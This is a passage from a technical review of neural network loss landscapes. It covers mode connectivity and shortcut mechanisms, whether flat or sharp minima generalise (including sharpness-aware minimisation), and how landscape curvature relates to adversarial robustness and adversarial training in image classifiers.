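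A simple curved path of low loss connected models that followed the box to models that used the picture, but no straight path of low loss did, even after alignment. Lubana and colleagues therefore conjecture that two models must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them after allowing for symmetries. They present this in the abstract as a demonstrated result, but they prove it only for a network with one hidden layer on simplified data.

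The researchers also tested this by fine-tuning box-following models on images without boxes. With a small or medium learning rate, the new model usually stayed connected to the old one and kept following the box whenever one was present. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two models and the new one ignored the box. Retraining a model on clean data may therefore fail to remove its reliance on a misleading cue.

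They then used the barrier as a tool. Their method fine-tunes on 2,500 clean images while deliberately raising the loss on the line back to the original model. It also pushes the network to represent images of a class in the same way with and without the box. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original training images had boxes:

| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Lubana and colleagues' method |
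|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the right class | 98.4% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Box kept, picture replaced | 83.4% | 8.8% |

In the last row, a high score means the model still follows the box. The ordinary model follows it most of the time, while the other scores slightly below chance, as it should. The method worked less well on CIFAR-100 when 90% of the training images had a cue. In that case, the model still followed the cue for 46% of the replaced pictures.

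This is the best evidence that barriers and mechanisms are linked, because the researchers created a barrier and the behaviour changed. But they also trained the model directly to ignore the box, and they report that both parts of the method were necessary. The barrier encouraged a different mechanism but didn't determine which one, and the direct training selected the one they wanted.

### From a barrier to a mechanism

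A barrier can separate two networks that compute exactly the same function, as in the toy network with output $uvx$. The loss halfway between $(10, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 10)$ is about 600, and choosing points further out along the valley raises the barrier without limit. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves a similar result for networks with several layers, and shows that reordering the units of the first two layers does not always help. It suggests that such barriers may be rare in practice because SGD reaches only a small part of the set of minima.

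Averaging two networks can also create a barrier by weakening their signals. If two matched units have equal variance and a correlation of 0.4, the average of their signals has only 70% of the original variance, and this reduction builds up over many layers. Jordan and colleagues (2022) call this variance collapse in *REPAIR*. Rescaling the signals inside the averaged network lowers the barrier, so at least part of it comes from the way researchers combine the networks.

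These other causes make Lubana and colleagues' conjecture hard to apply to ordinary networks. Two standard-width ResNet-20s trained on the same images still have a large barrier after alignment. They may use different features, the search may have missed a better order, or a different symmetry may be involved. You can't tell which explanation is right from the barrier's height. You would need to change the images and compare the networks' answers, as Lubana and colleagues did.

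The absence of a barrier is even weaker evidence that two models use the same mechanism. In the toy example with loss $(u+v-1)^2$, the flat valley floor connects models that rely on different inputs. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions and expect them when the two mechanisms are similarly complex. *Understanding AI from the Inside* likewise concludes that a barrier suggests different mechanisms but that its absence doesn't guarantee the same one.

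Two networks can also depend on the same inputs and give the same answers but compute those answers differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies networks that learn clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Some place the numbers around a circle and add their angles. Others, with only slightly different designs, work from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions. Lubana and colleagues' definition would count the two methods as the same mechanism if both networks always gave the right answer, because both would respond identically to every change of input.

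*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two kinds of network share a method at a more abstract level. In both, each group of units narrows down the possible answers and the network combines the results, in an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. (In the exact version, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 5 are enough to identify any whole number from 0 to 14.) Whether the networks use different mechanisms therefore depends on how detailed the description is, and the height of a barrier can't show which level of detail is right.

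## Do flatter minima generalise better?

Sharpness describes a single trained network, so it would be a convenient way to predict how well that network will do on new data. The usual argument for flatter minima is that the training loss and test loss come from different examples, so their surfaces differ slightly. If the test surface is the training surface shifted sideways, a network at the bottom of a wide valley is still near the bottom after the shift, while a network in a narrow valley may be far up the side.

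If a valley with curvature $k$ shifts by $s$, the loss at the old minimum rises by $\tfrac12 ks^2$. A shift of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss if the curvature is 1 and 0.5 if it is 100.

Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown (2023), in *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations*, object that nobody has justified assuming a sideways shift. If the test surface instead differs from the training surface by irregular bumps, a flat minimum can have the larger gap between training and test loss. The shift may also vary from place to place. Suppose the correct answer in the toy network with output $uvx$ is 1 in training but 1.1 in testing. The nearest point of the new valley is about 0.07 from $(1,1)$ but only 0.01 from the much sharper minimum at $(10,0.1)$. The smaller shift cancels the greater sharpness, so the test loss is 0.01 at both minima.

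Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a different argument in the 1990s, based on how much information it takes to describe a network. In a flat region, rough values of the weights are good enough. If a weight can be off by 0.1 instead of 0.001, storing it takes about 6.6 fewer bits. A network with a shorter description is simpler, so it should be less likely to overfit. According to *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026), Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also argued that flatness alone doesn't guarantee a short description, and that a minimum should be equally flat for each parameter.

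### Large batches and sharp minima

The best-known evidence comes from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six classifiers with batches of 256 examples and again with batches containing a tenth of the training data. They ran each version five times, until the loss stopped improving. Their measure of sharpness is the largest relative rise in loss inside a small box around the solution:

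$$\phi=100\times\frac{\max L(\theta')-L(\theta)}{1+L(\theta)}$$

The box lets each weight $\theta_i$ move by up to $\varepsilon(|\theta_i|+1)$. These are the averages for $\varepsilon=0.001$:

| Task and network | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
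| Speech sounds | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, shallow | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| CIFAR-100, deep | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

The large-batch solution was sharper and less accurate in all six cases, although both versions fitted the training data well. A larger increase in sharpness did not always come with a larger drop in accuracy. Large batches made the digit network 167 times as sharp and lowered its accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while they made the deep CIFAR-100 network 33 times as sharp and lowered its accuracy by 5.3 points.

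Keskar and colleagues suggest that the noise in small batches pushes training out of narrow basins. They also tried to improve large-batch training, for example by adding altered copies of the examples to the data. These changes narrowed the accuracy gap with small-batch training, but the minima stayed relatively sharp. Something other than sharpness may therefore explain part of the gap.

Large batches also give a network far fewer updates per pass through the data. *Train longer, generalize better* found that the weights' distance from their starting point grows with the logarithm of the number of updates, and it proposes closing the generalisation gap by training longer. Li and colleagues' VGG-9 experiment, described earlier, showed that adding weight decay can reverse whether the small-batch or large-batch solution looks flatter.

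### The rescaling objection

As described earlier, rescaling a ReLU network's layers can sharpen a minimum without changing the function. Dinh and colleagues use the same rescaling to show a problem with Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's definition of flatness, the size of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly the same. In a network with one hidden layer, that region has infinite volume around every minimum where neither layer's weights are all zero, so all these minima count as equally flat. In the toy landscape, the region is a strip along the hyperbola $uv=1$. The strip gets thinner as $u$ grows, but its area is infinite.

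The width of Keskar and colleagues' box depends partly on the size of the weights, but this helps less than it might because the "+1" in the formula largely determines the width for weights well below 1. Between $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ in the toy landscape, their measure rises about ninefold, while the curvature rises fiftyfold.

The objection proves that sharp minima can generalise, but not that ordinary training produces such lopsided networks or that a very flat minimum can generalise badly. Flatness could still be useful if researchers measured it in a way that rescaling can't affect, or claimed only that the flattest solutions generalise well.

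### Adjusting for the size of the weights

Li and colleagues' claim that sharpness tracks test error rested on judging filter-normalised plots by eye. Later researchers turned the same kind of correction for scale into a number called adaptive sharpness. One common version is

$$S(\theta)=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\rho|\theta_i|}\big[L(\theta+\delta)-L(\theta)\big]$$

Each weight can change by at most a fixed fraction $\rho$ of its own size, so the toy network gets the same score at $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$.

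Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. For example, a classifier with one weight $w$ and one training example might have the loss $\ln(1+e^{-w})$. It classifies the example correctly at both $w=2$ and $w=10$, but the curvature is 0.105 at $w=2$ and 0.000045 at $w=10$. Multiplying by $w^2$ to adjust for the size of the weight gives 0.42 and 0.0045, so the more confident classifier still looks about 90 times flatter. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also computed sharpness after rescaling each network's outputs to a standard spread.

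### Tests on modern networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a strong hypothesis, that sharpness is highly correlated with test error, and a weak one, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp models do too. They compared only models with the same design and training data. To measure the correlation, they scored each pair of models 1 if the sharper model had the higher test error and −1 if it had the lower, then averaged the scores. A negative correlation means that flatter models tended to do worse.

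| Models | What varied | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, random dropping of units or layers, learning rate | Near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image-and-text model, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length and other settings | Little use on ImageNet; negative on sketches and other unusual images |
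| 50 copies of BERT fine-tuned to judge sentence pairs | Random seed | Never above 0.04 |
| 200 ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, augmentation and other settings | Strong among models with the same augmentation; 0.30 and −0.36 in two overall comparisons |
| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | The same settings | −0.68 without rescaled outputs |

None of these groups supported either hypothesis. The BERT result is especially clear because the models' error on one set of trick sentences ranged from 45% to 95%. The CIFAR-10 comparisons included only networks with a training error of 1% or less, so poor fits to the training data can't explain why neither hypothesis was supported there.

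Sharpness often reflected the learning rate instead. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that gradient descent on the full dataset drives the largest curvature up to 2 divided by the learning rate, while the noise from small batches usually keeps it lower. The review takes this as support for the idea that flatter minima generalise better. But in the CLIP models, a high learning rate went with flatter solutions and also changed more of what the model had learned from its original, much larger dataset. That change made the flatter models worse on unusual images.

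*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) questions whether SGD tends towards flat minima. In a model simple enough to solve exactly, it finds that SGD reduces fluctuations in training, which leads to flatter solutions only under special conditions.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also argue that no single measure of sharpness can work for all data. Their example is a network that multiplies each input $x_i$ by $u_iv_i$. With suitable rescaling, its average-case sharpness is the sum of the sizes of these products, and its worst-case sharpness is the largest of them. A network with products $(1,0,0)$ scores 1 on both measures, while one with products $(0.6,0.6,0.6)$ scores 1.8 on average-case sharpness and 0.6 on worst-case. The average-case measure therefore suits a task where only a few inputs matter, and the worst-case measure suits one where many do. Choosing between them requires knowing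 something about how many inputs matter.

da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, offer a different explanation for the poor results in transformers. Adaptive sharpness corrects for multiplying one weight and dividing another, but not for the larger set of symmetries in attention heads. Their measure treats all the equivalent settings as one point and follows curved paths between points. They report stronger correlations with generalisation than any they knew of, in both vision transformers and language models. These results weaken the case against sharpness as a predictor, though something like the learning rate could still drive both sharpness and performance.

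*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) also replaces ordinary distance between weights. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small change in the weights changes the model's predictions.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

If flatness helps, training for it should improve a network. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Pierre Foret and colleagues introduced, tries to lower the worst loss within a distance $\rho$ of the current weights. Each step works as follows:

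1. Compute the gradient at the current weights $\theta$.
2. Move uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $\theta+\rho\,\nabla L/\lVert\nabla L\rVert$.
3. Compute the gradient there.
4. Return to $\theta$ and take an ordinary downhill step using that second gradient.

At $(2,1)$ in the toy landscape, the gradient is $(2,4)$. With $\rho=0.1$, SAM moves uphill to about $(2.04,1.09)$, computes the gradient there, $(2.67,5.02)$, and uses it to update the original point, $(2,1)$. The second gradient doubles the computation in each step.

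SAM often works well. In *EFlat-LoRA*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a version of SAM that needs less computation for LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices. It replaces SAM's extra gradient calculation with a running average of earlier uphill moves. On a standard set of language tasks, a RoBERTa model trained this way did 1.0% better on average than with ordinary LoRA and 0.5% better than with full fine-tuning. They conclude that LoRA's generalisation is closely related to sharpness. But a method designed to find flat minima can also improve generalisation for other reasons.

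Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, found a case where it must. Their inputs are lists of numbers that are each 1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and studied four versions of a two-layer ReLU network:

| Version | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM's solution generalise? |
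|---|---|---|
| No bias terms | Yes | Yes |
| Bias terms in the first layer | No | No |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

The entries about the flattest solutions are proved, although the proof for batch normalisation requires a strong condition on the training data. The entries about SAM come from experiments.

A network with bias terms can memorise its training examples by giving each one a hidden unit that stays off for all the others. No solution that fits the examples is flatter. If there are 100 training examples and each input is a list of 30 numbers with two possible values each, this network fails on all but 100 of the roughly one billion possible inputs. Another solution is just as flat but gets every input right, so flatness alone doesn't determine how well a solution generalises.

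Some of the flattest solutions also fail to generalise in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales each example's hidden signals to a standard size. SAM still found a flattest solution that generalised, so something besides flatness must have guided it. The networks and task are very simple, but one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that the flattest minima always generalise.

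Flatness can still guarantee good performance under narrower conditions. Wen and colleagues prove that it does for their network without bias terms when the training set is somewhat larger than the number of inputs. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) derives a limit on the trace beyond which any guarantee that covers all equally flat minima becomes useless.

### Sharper networks that generalise better

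Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, tested whether common ways of improving generalisation make minima flatter. They trained ResNets, VGGs and vision transformers on three image datasets, with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. Each training recipe used the same ten sets of starting weights and the same data order, so matched runs differed only in the recipe.

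They used three measures of sharpness. The Fisher–Rao norm depends on how strongly the loss on each example responds when all the weights grow together. Relative Flatness combines the curvature of the final layer with the size of its weights and, despite its name, is higher for sharper solutions. The third is the average change in loss after small changes to the weights. They also tested accuracy on corrupted images and calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

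| Training | Test accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on corrupted images | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative Flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 0.186 | 58.6% | 0.032 | 35 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 0.174 | 58.6% | 0.065 | 60 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 0.108 | 66.3% | 0.107 | 75 |
| Weight decay and SAM | 80.2% | 0.096 | 67.1% | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 0.077 | 68.8% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
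| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 0.014 | 71.4% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The baseline network was the flattest, but it had the lowest accuracy and the worst calibration. The networks trained with augmentation and SAM were more than 100 times as sharp on both measures shown and did better in every other column. They were also more consistent, with two runs giving different answers on 7% of the test images, compared with 28% for two baseline runs. Filter-normalised plots often showed broader minima for the regularised networks even though they were sharper on the numerical measures, which is further evidence against judging flatness from such plots.

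Sharper networks did not always perform better. On CIFAR-10, weight decay alone increased sharpness but improved only calibration. On CIFAR-100, weight decay made the network sharper and slightly less accurate (52.1% against 53.0%). On Tiny ImageNet, which has more classes, SAM alone lowered the Fisher–Rao norm from 0.479 to 0.427 and raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7%, much as the traditional account predicts. Augmentation raised the norm there to 25.9 but accuracy to only 50.8%, and predictions from separate runs disagreed more often.

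Changing SAM's radius $\rho$ on CIFAR-10 gave a similarly mixed picture:

| Radius | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 72.0% | 0.032 |
| 0.0025 | 73.3% | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 79.4% | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 83.5% | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 62.9% | 14.8 |

SAM's smallest radius made the network flatter and improved its performance. Larger radii also improved performance but made the network sharper, until the radius became so large that performance collapsed. Mason-Williams and colleagues conclude that no one level of sharpness is best. They suggest that SAM makes a network robust to changes in some important directions without lowering broader measures of sharpness.

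Confidence may explain part of these results. The Fisher–Rao norm they computed shrinks towards zero as the probability a network gives the right answer approaches 1 on every training image, as in the classifier with one weight above. Adding the reported test accuracy to the reported gap gives a training accuracy of 100% for the baseline, 99.0% with augmentation and 97.7% with augmentation and SAM, so the sharper networks trained with augmentation fitted the training images less closely. SAM alone also reached 100%, so unequal training accuracy can't explain its higher sharpness, but unequal confidence still might. Earlier work by Diego Granziol, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that networks with large weights can look deceptively flat under the usual loss for classifiers. A fairer comparison would match the networks' training loss as well as their starting points.

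### Where the correlation holds

Flatness is a better guide to generalisation when the networks differ only in settings such as batch size and learning rate. This was the case for Keskar and colleagues' networks and for Andriushchenko and colleagues' ResNets with the same augmentation. Among Mason-Williams and colleagues' unregularised CIFAR-10 networks, flatter ones also had smaller gaps between training and test accuracy. *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023) reports a strong correlation between sharpness and held-out loss on images of handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10. These results come mostly from small image tasks.

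The correlation between sharpness and test error weakens or reverses in collections that mix networks trained with different augmentation or regularisation, and in many collections of transformers. Mason-Williams and colleagues warn about Simpson's paradox, where a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. For example, two networks in one group could have sharpness scores of 1 and 2 and test errors of 20% and 22%, while two in another group have scores of 5 and 6 and errors of 10% and 12%. The sharper network in each group has the higher error, but across all four networks, higher sharpness goes with lower error.

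Mason-Williams and colleagues cite an experiment on grokking in which Ting Han and colleagues stopped networks from reaching flatter solutions, as measured by Relative Flatness. This held back the networks' late improvement on new data. The intervention is better evidence for a causal role than a correlation would be, but it concerns one measure in an unusual kind of training.

### Complexity and compression

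Mason-Williams and colleagues think sharpness reflects the complexity of the function a network has learned. To test this, they trained small networks to separate two concentric rings of points, and moved the rings closer together. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but the networks' minima became sharper as the gap narrowed. When the researchers randomised some of the labels instead, sharpness rose much further and test accuracy generally fell. A tight boundary between classes can therefore make a minimum sharp whether the network has learned a real pattern or memorised noise.

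They ran a similar test on CIFAR-10. With all the training labels random, the Fisher–Rao norm rose from 0.03 to 283, while Relative Flatness rose only from 34 to 47. They measured both on the correctly labelled images. A network trained on random labels isn't at a minimum of the loss on those images, so the rise in the Fisher–Rao norm may mainly reflect how badly the network fits the correct labels. The rings are better evidence, though Mason-Williams and colleagues have no formal definition of complexity and say that the causal relationship is unresolved.

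Chen and colleagues propose instead that sharpness measures how strongly a network compresses its inputs, meaning how close together it sends similar ones. Their argument starts from a network that fits its training data perfectly under squared error. There, the trace of the Hessian equals the average squared sensitivity of the output to the weights. The first layer multiplies weights by inputs, so a change in the input acts much like a change in those weights. This gives a limit on the average sensitivity to the input:

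$$\text{sensitivity}\le\lVert W\rVert\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{1}{\lVert x_i\rVert^2}}\;\sqrt{S}$$

Here $W$ holds the first layer's weights, $x_i$ is the $i$th of $n$ training inputs, and $S$ is the trace, computed with half the squared error as the loss. The limit can be very loose. The toy network's sensitivity is 1 everywhere on the valley floor, but with an input of 1 the limit is 1.4 at $(1,1)$ and 100 at $(10,0.1)$.

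Experiments found a fairly consistent link between sharpness and sensitivity. In a VGG-11 network, the two fell together late in training, and both were lower with higher learning rates. Across 181 pretrained vision transformers, flatter models were also generally less sensitive, although a few families were exceptions. This trend appeared only after adjusting for the size of the weights and inputs. Sharpness was more closely correlated with compression than with the gap between training and test performance.

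Compression helps if new inputs differ from the training data by random noise, but it can hurt if small differences matter. Chen and colleagues give the example of a language model searching a long document for one fact. The model should ignore a typo in the document, but its answer has to change when the question is about a different fact.

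## What do landscapes show about resistance to adversarial inputs?

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. The change to a photograph can be too small for a person to notice. A model's resistance to such changes depends on its loss as a function of the input, which is a different surface from its loss as a function of the weights.

### Two surfaces

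The weight surface is the loss landscape discussed so far. An input surface shows how the loss changes as one input varies while the parameters stay fixed, so each input has its own surface. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so its input surface has 3,072 dimensions.

The loss surface over inputs can have a very different shape from the loss surface over weights. The toy networks with weights $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ compute the same function, so their input surfaces are identical, but the weight surface is 50 times as sharp at the second point. Rescaling the weights in this way can't change the input surface, which is an advantage for measures of input sharpness such as the one *The Curvature Rate λ* (2025) proposes.

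Adversarial training connects the surfaces. Instead of minimising the loss on the original examples, it minimises the worst loss within a distance $\epsilon$ of each one:

$$L_\epsilon(\theta)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\;\max_{\lVert x'-x_i\rVert\le\epsilon}\ell(\theta;x')$$

Researchers usually approximate the maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack takes a small step that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the limit, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, $\epsilon$ is usually 8, which means the attack can change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

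### Curvature around an input

Suppose a classifier gets an input right as long as the loss stays below some threshold. Let $c$ be the remaining climb to the threshold, $g$ the gradient with respect to the input, and $\nu$ the largest curvature. If the surface were straight, an attacker would need a change of at least $c/\lVert g\rVert$. Upward curvature shortens the distance. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proved that if the surface is close to a parabola, the smallest successful change $r^*$ satisfies

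$$\lVert r^*\rVert\ge\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\lVert g\rVert^2}}-1\right)$$

With $c=1$ and $\lVert g\rVert=1$, the limit falls from about 1 when the curvature is near zero to 0.5 when the curvature is 4 and 0.2 when it is 40.

Fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on adversarial images sharply reduced the curvature of the loss around test images. It also made simple attacks almost as effective as elaborate ones. With changes of up to 4, the original network's accuracy was 38.0% under a one-step attack and 0.2% under a 20-step attack. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. On a nearly straight surface, the first gradient already points towards the worst change, so further steps add little.

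To find out whether low curvature causes resistance or only accompanies it, they fine-tuned ordinary networks with a penalty on curvature, a method they call CURE:

$$\lVert\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $z$ is the direction of a one-step attack and $h$ is a small distance. The penalty is zero if the slope stays the same along that direction. Unlike adversarial training, CURE never trains the network to have a low loss on the altered image. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10, with a 20-step attack and changes of up to 8:

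| Network and test images | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, attacked images | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| ResNet-18, original images | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| Wide ResNet, attacked images | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |
| Wide ResNet, original images | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |

The penalty produced most of the benefit of adversarial training. But the CURE and adversarially fine-tuned networks had very similar curvature, so curvature probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the last two columns. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that finer features of the surface or imperfect settings might explain the rest.

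### Smooth plots that hide an attack

A surface can also look smooth because its gradients carry no information. Take the one-weight classifier from the previous section and let its input $x$ vary, so that the loss is $\ln(1+e^{-wx})$ and the answer is right whenever $x$ is positive. At $x=0.1$, a change of just over 0.1 fools it, whatever the size of $w$. Multiplying $w$ by 100 makes the classifier more confident but no more resistant:

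| | $w=10$ | $w=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature at $x=0.1$ | 20 | Almost zero |
| Smallest change that reaches the boundary | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Estimate from the slope and curvature at $x=0.1$ | 0.103 | About $6\times10^{18}$ |
| Guarantee from the largest curvature anywhere | 0.097 | 0.0024 |

A plot around the confident classifier's input would be perfectly flat unless it extended as far as the decision boundary. A computer would probably round the gradient to zero, so PGD would have no direction to follow and the attack would fail.

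Many published defences seemed to work because attacks couldn't get useful gradients from them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were missing or wrong, random, or too small or large to use, which new attacks could get around. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked their wide network for this problem by running PGD for 100 steps, which lowered its accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. An attack that uses no gradients was weaker, leaving accuracy at 44.5%. Such checks make hidden weaknesses less likely but can't rule them out. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the five usual warning signs don't identify every case.

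Researchers still use plots as evidence of robustness. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) plots the loss around an image along its gradient and a random direction. *AdaGAT* (Liu et al., 2025) uses the direction found by a 20-step attack and a random one. Both papers present a flatter surface as a sign of greater robustness. Including an attack direction is better than using two random ones, but the plot still covers only two of an image's thousands of dimensions, and a different attack may find a direction in which the loss rises more.

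A guarantee has to cover every direction and every point within the limit. The bottom row of the table above gives such a guarantee, computed by putting the largest curvature anywhere into the earlier formula. The result is safe for both classifiers, though very conservative for the confident one. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) computes guarantees from proven upper bounds on a network's curvature. If no layer can enlarge a change to its input, the bound for the whole network is the sum of the bounds for its layers, and training can reduce that sum.

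### How adversarial training changes the weight surface

Adversarial training puts kinks in the loss surface over the weights, because the worst version of an input can change abruptly as the weights change. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with one weight $\theta$, an input of 1 and the loss $\ln(1+e^{\theta x})$, which is lower for more negative $\theta$. An attacker raises the input if $\theta$ is positive and lowers it if $\theta$ is negative. If the attacker can change the input by 0.6, the slope jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 at $\theta=0$. With a change of 1.2, the slope jumps from −0.1 to 1.1, so the lowest point is at $\theta=0$, where the model ignores its input.

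The researchers proved that a large enough limit has this effect on any linear classifier. They also trained LeNets on handwritten digits and ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with different limits. With larger limits, the networks had smaller gradients early in training and took longer to leave their starting region. Late in training, their gradients stayed large instead of shrinking towards zero. The 20 largest eigenvalues of the Hessian were also higher, and even curves trained to connect separate networks no longer had low loss along their whole length.

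To check where the sharpness came from, they moved the weights slightly in opposite directions and attacked both resulting networks. The attacks found nearly the same changes to the images when the weights moved along random directions, but much less similar changes when the weights moved along the direction of greatest curvature, as their explanation predicts.

Raising the limit on perturbation size gradually from zero can make adversarial training easier. On handwritten digits, this lowered the error under a PGD attack from 8.6% to 6.6%. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the best schedule lowered it from 55.0% to 53.5%. Very narrow digit networks failed to train with a constant limit but trained well with a rising one. The final loss surface was the same in both cases, so good solutions existed that training with a constant limit couldn't reach. This is good evidence about why adversarial training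 is hard, because changing the surface during training changed the outcome.

### Perturbing the weights during training

Adversarial training also overfits badly. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) describes a ResNet-18 that resisted attacks on 84% of its training images but only 43% of its test images. The gap widened late in training, while filter-normalised plots of the weight surface got sharper. The researchers therefore tried to flatten the surface directly with a method called adversarial weight perturbation (AWP):

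1. Alter the images in the batch with PGD.
2. Move the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on those images, by at most a fraction $\gamma$ of each layer's norm.
3. Compute the gradient there, return to the original weights and use that gradient for an ordinary training step.

The last two steps are much like SAM's. They add about 8% to the training time, because making the adversarial images already takes most of it. The table gives accuracy on attacked test images, both at the best point of each run and at the end:

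| Images | Best, without AWP | Best, with AWP | End, without AWP | End, with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 53.4% | 59.1% | 44.5% | 55.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.8% | 55.4% | 44.4% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.2% | 30.7% | 20.8% | 30.3% |

On CIFAR-10, AWP raised the final network's accuracy under attack by 10.3 percentage points, but stopping ordinary adversarial training at its best point would have gained 8.4, so AWP added only about 1.9 points beyond early stopping. The improvement also held up against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. AWP raised a wide ResNet's accuracy under those attacks from 52.6% to 54.0%.

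### Flatness across many methods

The AWP researchers judged flatness from plots. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021), Stutz, Hein and Schiele measured it for many versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their average-case measure is the mean rise in loss on attacked images when each layer's weights move randomly by up to half their norm. Their worst-case measure uses the most damaging move they could find within 0.075% of the norm. They generated new attacks after every move, because old attacks work less well on changed weights and would make the surface look too flat.

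Lower numbers mean flatter minima in this selection of their results:

| Training | Error on attacked test images | Average-case rise | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AutoAugment (varied image changes) | 54.0% | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| AWP | 54.3% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| Entropy-SGD (seeks flat regions) | 58.6% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| Averaging weights over training | 60.0% | 1.28 | 5.98 |
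| Ordinary adversarial training | 62.8% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Across all the models, the loss on attacked test images had a correlation of 0.85 with the average-case measure and 0.54 with the worst-case measure. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) is designed to reduce the worst-case rise in loss, yet seven of the other methods tested had a smaller worst-case rise. The plots for AWP looked flat in random directions and very sharp in adversarial ones.

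Much of the correlation between flatness and robustness reflects overfitting. Stutz and colleagues divided their methods into good, average and poor groups by their error at the end of training. With early stopping, the poor group's mean error fell from 61.0% to 54.4%, below the average group's 56.0%. Stopping early also gave flatter minima. Flatness therefore tracks how far a run has overfitted, and may be less useful for judging which method is best when each stops at the right time.

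The results of Stutz and colleagues are compatible with those of Liu and colleagues, who found sharper minima when training against stronger attacks. Liu and colleagues compared surfaces with different limits on the attacker, while Stutz and colleagues compared solutions under a single limit. A stronger attacker can make the whole surface sharper even if the most robust networks on it sit in its flatter parts.

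The studies also measure sharpness differently. Stutz and colleagues rescaled one network's weights without affecting its robustness, and its largest eigenvalue changed from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936, depending on the direction. They found no correlation between that eigenvalue and robustness. Liu and colleagues corrected their eigenvalues for the size of the loss but not the size of the weights, so some of the extra sharpness they found could come from the scale of the weights.

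### Can flat weights guarantee resistance?

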